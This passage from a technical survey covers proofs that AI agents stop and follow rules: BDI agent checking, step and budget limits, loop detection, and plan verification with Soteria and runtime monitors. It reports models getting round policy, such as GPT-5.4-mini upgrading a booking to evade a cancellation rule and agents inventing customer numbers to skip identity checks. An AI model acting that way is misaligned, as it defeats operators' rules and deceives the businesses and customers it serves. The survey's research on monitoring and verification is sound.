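| A satellite whose thrusters never fail eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, if one thruster may fail but switching fuel lines always works | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| If any of three thrusters may fail, the satellite eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
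| The leader eventually believes that four satellites have formed a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Whenever the leader believes that they are in a square, it later believes that they are in a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The proofs depend on strong assumptions. The first proof assumes that the satellite always receives a plan when it requests one, and that carrying out the plan always leads it to believe it has arrived. The proof then only has to show that the program requests the plan, carries it out and doesn't drop the goal along the way. The proofs about the leader assume that every satellite it instructs eventually reports that it is in position.

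The checking was still useful because AJPF found situations for which the agent had no suitable plan, even though the team had already tested the software in simulation and on physical test satellites. In one, a report of a newly broken thruster arrived after the agent had aborted its manoeuvre. In another, a thruster the agent had repaired was reporting a fault again. The researchers added plans for these cases.

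AJPF is slow, taking over an hour for 16,609 states, while SPIN had needed at most 20 seconds for models of up to 200,000. The two tools' states are not directly comparable, but AJPF has to run the agent's interpreter to produce each new one. When Dennis and colleagues tried to extend the second result in the table to all three thrusters, the problem became too large to set up in a reasonable time.

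### Vehicles and later applications

A proof about an agent can also build on a proof about the machine it controls. For a car with adaptive cruise control, other researchers had proved that a formula for the safe distance prevents collisions. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent with the goal of reaching the speed limit, and proved that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. If the sensors and the distance calculation are right, this goal does not make the agent accelerate when the distance is unsafe.

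Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, applied AJPF to vehicles that follow one another closely behind a human-driven leader. To join such a platoon, a vehicle requests permission from the leader, changes lane, and switches on automatic speed control and then automatic steering. One requirement is that automatic steering comes on only when the vehicle is close enough to the one in front.

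The agent keeps trying to join until it believes it has completed all the steps. It could therefore stop too early if that belief is false, or keep trying forever if it never forms the belief.

AJPF could not check the whole platoon and cannot handle deadlines. Kamali and colleagues used it to check each vehicle's decisions and checked the timing with Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata. They could check decisions and timing separately because none of their requirements put a deadline on a belief. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) adds reasoning about the road space each vehicle needs.

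More recent work uses AJPF for robots in places that are dangerous for people. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) checks an inspection robot's decision-making program against a contract that states what the program must guarantee. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends BDI agents partly because AJPF can check the code that will run on the robot before deployment, without slowing the robot down in use. It gives the example of checking that the agent will eventually believe it has reached the goal location. A robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy this property without reaching the goal, because the property only concerns what the agent believes.

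## Step limits and static checks: proving that an LLM agent stops

A BDI agent follows plans that a programmer wrote in advance, so a model checker can go through them. An LLM agent instead chooses each action by having a large language model generate text, and no known method can prove what the model will generate for every input. A proof that the agent stops therefore has to hold whatever the model generates, and a simple counter that limits the number of steps is enough to provide one.

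### The agent loop and its counter

Most LLM agents run a loop like this one, which developers often call ReAct, short for reasoning and acting:

1. Send the model the task and a history of everything that has happened so far.
2. If the model replies with a final answer, return it and stop.
3. Otherwise the reply names a tool, such as a web search or a command that edits a file. Run the tool.
4. Add the result to the history and go back to step 1.

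The model may never give a final answer, so developers usually set a step limit. With a limit of 20, the number of rounds left is a ranking function, so the agent stops after at most 20 rounds if every model call and tool call returns. If a tool waits forever for a web server, the agent never finishes the round.

A budget of tokens or money also guarantees that an agent stops, if every round uses at least some minimum amount. (Tokens are the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes.) *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) proves this for an agent with one budget for tools, B_tool, and another for tokens, B_tok. If neither budget ever rises and at least one falls by at least ζ > 0 in each round, the loop ends after at most (B_tool + B_tok)/ζ rounds, rounded up. Like ε in a QNP, ζ prevents the loop from continuing forever through smaller and smaller decreases.

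### How limits multiply

Suppose an agent can revise a report up to 10 times. Each revision can take up to 25 turns of the loop, and the software that contacts the model makes up to 3 attempts per turn. The agent can then make up to 10 × 25 × 3 = 750 model calls, although none of the three limits looks large. If a scheduler also restarts a failed job once, the maximum is 1,500.

The termination proof uses a lexicographic ranking function, the triple (revisions left, turns left, attempts left). Whenever an outer counter falls, the inner ones go back up, as in the parcel loop with customer-set allowances. Here they always return to the same fixed values, so the total is bounded.

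Every layer needs its own limit. If the number of revisions is unlimited, the agent makes at most 75 calls per revision but may go on revising forever.

### Agents that start other agents

Some agents delegate work by starting new agents, so limiting each agent's steps doesn't guarantee that the whole system stops. If every agent may take 20 steps and each step may start another agent, the first agent can start 20 others, which can start 400 more, and so on indefinitely. Allowing only three generations, including the first agent, ensures that the system stops, but the agents can still take 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 steps in total.

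The remedy is to make each agent pay for its children out of its own budget. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires, for every agent A,

c_A + Σ B_child ≤ B_A,

where B_A is the agent's budget, c_A is what it spends itself, and the sum runs over the budgets of its children. An agent without children spends at most its budget. If the same is true of all of A's children and their descendants, then A and its descendants together spend at most B_A. Working upwards in this way shows that the whole system never exceeds the first agent's budget. Retries draw on the same budget, so their number doesn't matter. A program can check the planned budgets before the first model call, but something still has to stop each agent when its share runs out.

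*Agent Contracts* (2026) also limits the total use by all agents, and returns the unused budget of finished agents to a common pool. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) also requires that a child have no broader permissions than its parent and no larger budget for any resource. Limiting each child's budget would not be enough by itself, because a parent with 100 calls could start ten children with 100 calls each. Starting an agent must also use up part of the budget, or agents with empty budgets could keep starting more agents forever.

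### A bounded loop with machine-checked proofs

Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, defines agent loops in a version of the lambda calculus, a small formal language in which programs are functions. The loop has the form fixₙ e, where n is the step limit and e is the body. The body receives the current state v and a function that runs the loop again with a limit one lower:

fixₙ e v = e (fixₙ₋₁ e) v for n > 0,

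fix₀ e v = v.

An agent calls the function it received when it needs another round and returns a result when it has finished. Liu proves that fixₙ terminates if every model call and tool call does. Coq, the theorem prover now called Rocq, verified the proofs, which cover 42 theorems in 1,519 lines. The proofs assume that model and tool calls are total functions, which always return a value. Liu acknowledges that real services with timeouts and rate limits may not behave like that.

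The theorem also claims that the loop unfolds at most n times. The printed proof of this bound assumes that the body calls the loop again at most once per unfolding. An ordinary ReAct loop does, but the typing rules of λ_A do not require it. An agent that splits its task in two and runs itself on each half makes two such calls. If T(n) is the largest possible number of unfoldings, then

T(0) = 0 and T(n) = 1 + 2T(n − 1), which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

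For n = 20, that is 1,048,575 unfoldings instead of 20. The loop still terminates, because each call has a lower limit than the one before, but n is a poor predictor of when it will stop.

The difference affects cost estimates. Liu uses the theorem to estimate, before deployment, the most an agent can spend. With a limit of 20 and a price of $0.01 per call, the estimate is $0.20. A body that calls the loop twice could cost more than $10,000 under the same limit, even with one model call per unfolding. The estimate is also too low for an ordinary loop if tools cost money, since each round can call both the model and a tool. In the experiments, Liu allows for two calls per round and gives a maximum of $0.40.

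### When a cut-off run looks finished

Under the rule for fix₀, a loop that reaches its limit returns the current state. An agent normally ends its run by calling a tool named "terminate", which in λ_A also returns the current state unchanged, so the program that started the agent gets the same kind of result in both cases. If the agent had to fix five bugs and reached its limit after fixing three, the result may not show that two remain. Liu writes in the informal overview that an exhausted loop produces an error value, but under the formal rule it returns the current state.

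A framework, the library on which developers build an agent, can avoid this confusion. The OpenAI Agents SDK, for example, raises an error when an agent exceeds its maximum number of turns. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a loop that runs a worker and then an independent check, and that always ends in one of five labelled states:

- DONE: the result passed the check.
- HALT: the budget ran out before any result passed.
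- PAUSE: the loop is waiting for somebody's approval.
- KILLED: somebody used the emergency stop.
- ERROR: the check could not reach a verdict.

Of the five states, only DONE indicates anything about the result. A termination proof shows that the loop ends in one of the five, but it doesn't establish how often that state is DONE.

### Missing limits in configuration files

Developers often describe an agent in a configuration file that lists its model, instructions, tools and step limit. Liu built a tool that checks such files for defects and ran it on 835 configurations from GitHub. It classed 786 (94.1%) as "structurally incomplete", but an agent with an incomplete file may still work, because developers often put the missing parts in the accompanying Python code. Liu inspected 50 of the reported errors by hand and found that 27 were genuine. When the tool also read the Python code, it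 still reported those 27, with only one false alarm.

In 483 configurations, the checker found no "terminate" tool that would let the agent end its run. For 300 of these, the framework has its own way of stopping the agent. Another 95 have a step limit, so the agent stops only when it reaches that limit. The remaining 88, about 11% of all the configurations, specify no way to stop. Liu calls these real risks, although code outside the configuration file could still set a limit.

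### Searching programs for endless loops

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) present IAL-Scan, a five-stage tool that searches program code for a fault they call an infinite agentic loop. This is a path through the program that can repeat costly actions, such as model calls, without an effective limit.

1. It reads the Python code and records loops, model calls, tool calls, changes to stored data, limits and exits.
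2. It adds steps that don't appear as ordinary function calls, because a framework makes them. One example is a rule that sends a tool's result back to the model.
3. It builds a graph from these facts and, like Sieve, looks for cycles in its strongly connected components.
4. For each cycle that can repeat a costly action or keep adding to stored data, it checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A turn limit on an inner agent doesn't count if an outer loop can start that agent again and again.
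5. A language model, GPT-5.5, reviews the remaining candidates and removes likely false alarms.

The following loop is a simplified version of code that Hou and colleagues found in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA.

    repeat for ever:
        reply := model(history)
        if reply contains neither a tool call nor text:
            add "Respond with a real output." to history
        else:
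            return reply

The loop ends when the model returns a usable reply. But if the model keeps returning empty replies, the program keeps calling it, with a longer history each time. IAL-Scan doesn't count an exit as a limit if the exit depends on the model's output. A counter that ends the loop after five empty replies would fix the fault.

Of 6,549 repositories, 264 contained candidates, 340 in all. GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74 reports, and manual review confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

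| Pattern | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error without a limit | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 |
| Agents talking to each other without a turn limit | 14 |
| Cycle in a workflow without an effective limit | 9 |
| Messages that set off the same processing again | 7 |
| Agents that restart, delegate to or evaluate one another | 5 |

The six false alarms were loops with a real limit that IAL-Scan had not recognised, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

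### Why 68 is not a failure rate

The reviewers confirmed the failures in 47 of 6,549 agent projects, or 0.7%, by reading code. This shows that the loops have no effective limit, but not that any of them has run without stopping in use. The NVIDIA loop, for example, might end on its first pass in every real conversation.

The number of unlimited loops that IAL-Scan missed is also unknown, and a project without a report may still contain one. Hou and colleagues compared IAL-Scan with a coding agent and with direct questions to GPT-5.5, and found seven failures that only those methods had reported. They compared them only on the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found candidates, so they did not measure what it missed in the other 6,285. The results of the filtering stage also vary between runs. In three runs on the same candidates, IAL-Scan reported 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed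 failures.

IAL-Scan covers only Python programs built with one of eight frameworks, and it leaves out agents that make no progress for reasons the code doesn't reveal. For example, it doesn't report an agent that repeats the same useless search 50 times and then stops at its 50-step limit, because the limit works. Users may well encounter this failure more often than an endless loop.

### Loops inside a single model call

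A limit on the number of calls doesn't limit the length of each call. A model generates one token at a time until it produces a marker that ends the text. Reasoning models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and sometimes they repeat the same passage until they reach a token limit. The call then returns, as the termination proof requires, but possibly without an answer.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models loop on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. It counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. The rate depends strongly on temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. At low temperature, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters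 looped in 76% of responses and one with 32 billion in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the output of a larger one, looped in 30%, while the larger model looped in 4%. The small model's rate was 51% on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest.

Pipis and colleagues attribute much of this to imperfect learning and prove a simple result. Suppose that in each situation the training examples step forward with probability 1 − p and go back with probability p. The correct forward step is one of n actions, but it varies by situation and the model cannot learn which one is correct. The model then does best by giving each of the n actions probability (1 − p)/n, while going back keeps its full probability p. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each forward action gets 0.14, less than the 0.3 for going back, so at temperature 0 the model always goes back, even though 70% of its training examples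 went forward.

Pipis and colleagues also found that small errors tend to recur, so a model that reaches a similar point again is likely to make the same choice. Its confidence in continuing a repetition grows the longer the repetition lasts. Raising the temperature removes most loops, but the small models' responses remain much longer than their teacher's, which is why the researchers call temperature a stopgap.

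In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a test of 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and logical paradoxes. The table shows how often some of the models looped on LoopBench and, for comparison, on the 2025 AIME problems.

| Model | AIME 2025 | LoopBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.7% | 50.0% |
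| Qwen3-8B | 3.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 0% | 4.7% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier. The LoopBench rates don't apply to ordinary work because Duan and colleagues chose the tasks to provoke loops. Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in a family loop less, but Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship between size and looping. The difference may partly arise because many LoopBench failures are repeated digits in long calculations, which were common in models of every size.

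Duan and colleagues also tried to predict loops of repeated statements from the model's internal activations. Their detector caught 64% to 76% of them, depending on the model, typically well over a thousand tokens before the repetition began. It also raised a false alarm on 24% to 34% of normal responses. If 5% of responses loop and the detector catches 74% of those but flags 28% of the others, only about one alarm in eight is correct, so an agent that stopped at every alarm would mostly interrupt normal responses.

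### Stopping when the answer stops changing

A fixed limit stops an agent regardless of its progress. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested a rule based on how much the answer's meaning changes between drafts. One agent writes an answer, another criticises it, and the first revises it. After each round, a program converts the new draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures the distance between this list and the previous draft's. The loop stops once this distance has been below 0.06 twice in a row.

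An earlier version of the project claimed that the drafts must converge. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has shown that each revision brings the drafts closer together by a fixed factor. In the tests, the distance between drafts shrank on average, but it shrank at every step in only about 5% of runs. Under the remaining termination theorem, the loop ends after at most T_max rounds. The proof uses only the round limit, so it would still hold without the rule about meaning.

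On 60 questions that require combining facts from several passages, the rule used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. Returning the first draft used 86% fewer tokens and had the highest average score of any practical method, 0.700 compared with 0.670 for six rounds. Choosing the best draft for each question with hindsight would have scored 0.785, but none of the rules could identify that draft. A draft that no longer changes may still be wrong. The questions had short answers, and a small language model scored them, so revision may be more useful for longer work.

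### Repeating, overrunning and stopping too soon

Agents can also fail to stop correctly without looping endlessly. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies problems that developers reported and lists two other stopping failures. Some systems keep running after they have met their stopping condition. In one report, an agent stopped after receiving a request to terminate, but the program around it kept running. Other systems stop too early. In one case, a chain of agents ended after the first agent. A lower step limit shortens overruns but cuts off more unfinished work.

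Cemri and colleagues (2025) developed a widely used classification of such failures. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they annotated more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies this classification to its own agents and gives the following shares:

- Repeating earlier steps without progress: 15.7%.
- Failing to recognise that the task is complete: 12.4%.
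- Stopping before the task is complete: 6.2%.

These appear to be shares of all recorded failures, not of all runs. The same paper reports that steps were repeated in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed runs. Repetition is therefore weak evidence that an agent is stuck. A rule that stopped an agent at its first repeated step would have interrupted most of those successful runs.

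### The proposal to build only systems that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that aligned AI systems should be designed to halt. They call a system aligned if a judge, a program that represents human values, approves its output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for arbitrary systems. They conclude that developers should build systems from a finite set of operations proved to be aligned, combined in ways that preserve alignment, rather than train a system first and try to verify it afterwards. The design should also include a halting constraint that forces the system into a final state after a limited number of steps, for example by using a global counter.

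A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, and so does any finite chain of such networks. Running them in a loop can break this guarantee, but a counter that limits the number of iterations restores it.

A guaranteed stop also ensures that the judge always receives an output to examine. Melo and colleagues use this in a design that replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless one it accepts, so the system releases only approved outputs, whatever the model inside does. This guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues recognise that writing a good one is the main difficulty. The guarantee also covers only one output at a time. A judge that accepts any payment below $1,000 will accept ten payments of $900 to the same fraudster. The proposal needs individually approved outputs to remain acceptable when combined, but they may not.

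Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. This is true if inputs have a fixed length, because a checker can try them all. But there are 2ᴸ inputs of L bits, and Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ steps as a tractable amount of work. Ten characters of ordinary text take up 80 bits, so checking every input of that length would take at least 2⁸⁰ steps. If inputs can have any length, the claim is false, because Rice's extended theorem applies even to programs that always halt.

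They also suggest training the system to obey the constraint, with a penalty for running too long that exceeds any possible reward. This is weaker than a counter. Their argument starts from the concern that a trained system may pursue something other than its specified objective, and such a system might ignore the penalty too.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting does not guarantee alignment. An agent limited to 20 steps can delete a customer database in its first step, and an agent that immediately returns an empty answer also satisfies the halting constraint. The limit can itself cause damage if it stops an agent that has deleted the old records but not yet written the new ones.

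## Checking LLM-written plans: proving more than that the agent stops

A step limit stops the agent whatever the language model generates, but it doesn't show that the agent did what the user asked or followed any rules along the way. To prove either, a developer needs a formal goal, formal rules, a model of what each action does, and a plan to check against them. Users write their requests in ordinary language, so the requests must first be translated into a formal language, often by a language model.

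### From a request to a finished task

Suppose the delivery robot's owner writes, "Take both parcels to the office, but don't go in during the meeting." Something can go wrong at each step between this request and the delivery.

1. A language model translates the request into a formal goal and rules. It may write a goal that mentions only one parcel.
2. The model, or a person, describes the places and actions. The description may leave out that the office door locks when the meeting starts.
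3. A planner or a language model writes a plan, which may break a rule or lead to a dead end.
4. A checker compares the plan with the goal, the rules and the description. It may run out of time.
5. The agent carries out the plan. A language model in charge of this may depart from the plan, and a tool may not behave as described.

Errors in the first two steps are the hardest to notice because every later step can still succeed. For example, if two parcels need delivering but the goal includes only one, even a verified plan validator accepts a plan that leaves the other at the depot.

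### How often a translation means the right thing

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls translation the bottleneck. Its main evidence comes from Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. Without worked examples, GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its files described the right problem. The best model fine-tuned for the task described the right problem 34.2% of the time.

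Planetarium counts a file as correct only if it is equivalent to a reference file. This is stricter than checking whether the resulting plan works, since a planner whose goal includes only one of two parcels might still carry both. The 24.8% is therefore not the share of tasks an agent would complete.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. The survey rates the certainty of this evidence "Very Low", the lowest of its four grades, meaning further studies would probably find substantially different figures. However, the gap between valid and correct files has a lasting cause, which is that no program can compare a formula with what the user had in mind, even though a parser can find every syntax error.

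The survey found the same pattern in translations into temporal logic. Leading models write syntactically correct formulas over 90% of the time, but none of the studies reports a semantic error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks. Some tools prompt the user to clarify ambiguous requirements, and others split a long requirement into simpler parts. Both methods reduce errors but don't guarantee a correct result.

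### Turning a plan into a model

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a related task. They gave it a description of a planning problem and a finished plan, and asked it to translate both for NuSMV, a model checker. The translation has four parts:

- True-or-false variables stand for the facts, and their initial values describe the starting situation.
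- Each action changes some variables, provided that its preconditions hold.
- A counter called "stage" makes the actions happen in the order of the plan.
- The property to check is F goal.

NuSMV then checks whether the plan reaches its goal. Ramani and colleagues used a simplified version of the plan verification task from the planning benchmark PlanBench, with each plan labelled "valid" or "invalid". For comparison, they also asked the language models to judge the plans without model checking.

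| Model | Method | No verdict | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o | Direct verdict | 0% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5 | Direct verdict | 0% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The F1 score combines the share of accepted plans that were valid with the share of valid plans that were accepted. Accuracy and F1 exclude cases in which NuSMV could not process the translation. If those count as failures, GPT-5 with NuSMV was correct in about 89% of cases. Most of its wrong verdicts rejected a valid plan, which is usually safer than accepting an invalid one.

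Both LLMs did better without the model checker. But a direct verdict comes with no proof, while an engineer can inspect a NuSMV model, and checking it can produce a counterexample. That advantage depends on whether the model describes the real plan, which the F1 score doesn't measure.

Suppose a plan is invalid because the robot tries to enter the office while the door is locked. When translating the plan, GPT-5 might leave out both the lock and the fact that driving out brings the robot into the corridor. NuSMV would then find that the robot never reaches the office, and its verdict of "invalid" would match the label despite the two errors in the translation. Ramani and colleagues report that some of GPT-5's models passed verification without fully reflecting the intent of the original plan.

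### Soteria and the cancelled reservation

An airline's rules for cancelling a booking are the same for every customer, so people can check a formal version once and reuse it. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea. A language model drafts formal rules from the company's written policy, along with a contract for each tool. Each contract has a precondition, which must hold before the tool is called, and a postcondition, which the tool guarantees afterwards. People then compare the draft with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules.

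For each request, a language model writes a plan as a guarded transition system. This is a transition system whose steps can have guards, conditions that must be true before the step is allowed. He and colleagues illustrate it with the request "Cancel reservation RES123" and two rules: the agent must first check that the customer hasn't already flown any part of the trip, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The model's first plan looks like this:

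    LOOKUP:       look up the reservation; go to CHECK_AGE
    CHECK_AGE:    work out the hours since booking; go to CHECK_RULES
    CHECK_RULES:  if hours ≤ 24, go to DO_CANCEL
                  otherwise go to NOT_PERMITTED
    DO_CANCEL:    cancel the reservation; go to DONE

The plan ends in DONE or NOT_PERMITTED. Soteria turns questions about the plan into verification conditions, which are formulas that must be true if the plan is correct, and passes them to Dafny, an automatic program verifier. Σ(s) stands for everything known about the plan's variables in state s, given the guards and postconditions on the way to s. Soteria checks three things.

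- **Tool contracts.** For every tool call with guard g and precondition P, Σ(s) ∧ g → P.
- **Progress.** In every state s where the plan doesn't end, Σ(s) must be possible, so that no part of the plan is unreachable. If the steps out of s have guards g₁ to gₙ, then Σ(s) → g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ, where ∨ means "or", so at least one step is always allowed.
- **Policy.** Every rule must hold at the end of every path.

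For the third check, Soteria adds a log of tool calls that exists only in the proof. The first rule now requires that, for every entry in the log of cancellations, the log of flown-status checks has an earlier entry with the same reservation number and the result "not flown". On the path to DONE, the plan cancels one reservation without checking whether the customer has flown, so Dafny rejects it before the agent calls any tool. The language model receives the name of the broken rule and tries again. The corrected plan adds a new state, CHECK_FLOWN, after LOOKUP.

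If no attempt passes all the checks, Soteria uses the plan for which Dafny proved the most. It can do so because a second program, the SpecMonitor, examines each tool call during execution and blocks any that would break a rule.

### What the progress check leaves out

The progress check finds dead ends. If the guards in CHECK_RULES were "hours < 24" and "hours > 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would leave the plan stuck, and Dafny would report it. Endless cycles are a different matter. Consider a plan that waits for a refund:

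    ASK:    get the status of the refund; go to CHECK
    CHECK:  if it is paid, go to DONE; otherwise go to ASK

Both states are reachable, and CHECK always allows one of its two steps, so the plan satisfies both progress conditions. If the airline never pays, the plan runs forever. The progress check proves the safety property G ¬stuck, but not F stopped.

Soteria excludes such plans by a separate rule, given in the appendix, that rejects any plan with a cycle. The rule is there because the translation for Dafny needs an order in which every state comes after all the states that lead to it. This order also gives a termination proof, because each step moves the plan to a later state, so the number of states still to come is a ranking function. The corrected cancellation plan ends after at most five steps, provided that every tool call returns.

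The drawback is that a plan cannot wait or retry until something happens, although it can repeat an action for each item in a list. Soteria can also interpret "eventually" as "before the plan ends". One of its rules requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and Dafny can check that every path with a write also contains the later read.

The termination proof covers the plan but not the agent that carries it out. That agent is also a language model, which receives the plan as a flowchart and may call other tools. When the SpecMonitor blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and tries again from the same point in the plan. If it proposes the same forbidden cancellation every time, it will never finish, even though it never breaks the rule. A stricter mode permits only the steps in the plan, but it also lets the agent try again after a rejected call. In the experiments, a cap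 of 100 steps per task ensured that runs ended.

The three checks also don't compare the plan with the user's request. A plan that looks up the reservation and then goes straight to NOT_PERMITTED reaches an end and breaks no rule. A plan can have its own contract, for example that the reservation ends up cancelled unless the policy forbids it, but this helps only if the contract captures what the user wanted.

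### Following the rules and completing the task

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 in airline customer service, 114 in customer service for an online shop, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks that use files and other tools. They compared it with an agent without guardrails and with three systems that check tool calls only during execution. With Soteria, all four language models followed all the formal rules in every task. No other system did so in more than 93% of tasks on any benchmark.

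Task success was much lower. Each cell in the table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule, first for the best of the four alternatives and then for Soteria.

| Language model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
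| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Soteria came first in every cell of the table, but most of the results come from single runs. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three attempts to repair a plan instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, one of the alternatives, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria's ten-point lead in the table's first cell may therefore be partly due to chance.

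On Toolathlon, two of the models completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without guardrails when rule violations are ignored. Claude Opus 4.6's completion rate fell from 30.2% to 18.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 16.3% to 9.3%. In many of the tasks completed without guardrails, the model had broken a rule, such as the one about reading files back.

The perfect record on following rules comes from the SpecMonitor, not from the proofs about plans. In the airline test, GPT-5.4-mini followed the rules in 74% of tasks with an unverified plan and in 80% with a verified one. Gemini 3 Flash followed them in 54% and 56%. A proof about a plan has limited effect when the agent is free to ignore the plan. Both models reached 100% only with the SpecMonitor.

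The record also refers only to the rules as formalised. He and colleagues corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the first version did not match the policy. The published rules still have a gap. In one run without guardrails, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a customer to business class, because business-class bookings can be cancelled at any time, and then cancelled the booking. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but none of the 24 airline rules forbids it, as long as the agent looks up the reservation again after the upgrade and checks that the customer hasn't flown.

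### The cost of blocking

Blocking a forbidden action prevents one violation, but the agent still has to finish the task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents recover after a block. They tested two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 165 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark used in Soteria's tests. In one of their three designs, the model proposes an action, and then the same model, with different instructions, checks it against the company's rules.

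This verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. When the verifier had intervened at least once, GPT-OSS-20B still completed 21% of the simpler tasks but almost none of the complex shop tasks. The agents with verifiers also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, which is the "tax" in the paper's title.

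Many of the remaining violations involved invented customer numbers. The rules require the agent to verify the customer's identity before it changes anything, but the models made up a number and carried on. In the original study, these invented numbers mainly explain why agents completed so many tasks in breach of the rules, whereas the survey by Dantas and colleagues describes the agents as stuck in a loop of blocked attempts.

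The abstract gives the 94% as a share of forbidden actions, but the introduction gives it as a share of runs, which would fully count a run where the verifier stops only one forbidden action out of ten. The verifier is a language model and makes mistakes. After three rejected proposals in a turn, the system lets the last one through, so it doesn't reliably block anything. The 5% is the level of safe success with a verifier, not the drop that the verifier caused. The survey also rates this evidence "Very Low" because it comes from one study of one benchmark without confidence intervals.

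Soteria combined strict blocking with much higher success rates. On similar tasks, its agents broke no formal rule and completed 35% to 90% of the tasks. Its models were stronger, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the method. A comparison within Soteria's airline test is more informative. Adding the SpecMonitor to a verified plan raised rule-abiding success from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash.

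Blocking calls without a plan had mixed effects on task completion. In the shop, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% of tasks without guardrails, counting those in which it broke a rule, but between 35.1% and 44.7% with the three systems that only check calls. In the airline test, AgentSpec raised GPT-5.4-mini's completion rate from 48% to 60%.

The information an agent has after a block probably matters more than the block itself. The survey describes Agent-C, which steers the language model towards a permitted tool call while the model is generating the call. With GPT-5, this raised conformance from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. Some of Soteria's gain, though, is unrelated to blocking. Without guardrails, Claude Opus 4.6 often gathered all the information for an exchange or a return and then handed the customer over to a human. With a plan that named the next action,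 it went ahead with the exchange or return.

### What it takes to answer every request

So far, one agent has carried out one plan. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, consider systems in which a "host agent" takes a request, splits it into subtasks and delegates these to tools and other agents. They define 30 properties in temporal logic, 16 for the host agent and 14 for the life of a subtask. The first is that every request eventually gets a response:

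G(request → F response).

This is the formula for the robot that serves an office all day. To prove it for a host agent, we can follow a request through the system and note what we must assume at each stage.

1. The language model works out what the user wants. Every call to the model must return. If the model asks the user to clarify something, the user must answer, and the model must at some point stop asking.
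2. The model divides the task into finitely many subtasks, with no cycle among their dependencies. If two subtasks each need the other's result, neither can start.
3. The host starts each subtask once those it depends on are complete. It must not pass over a subtask forever, which is a fairness assumption about its scheduler.
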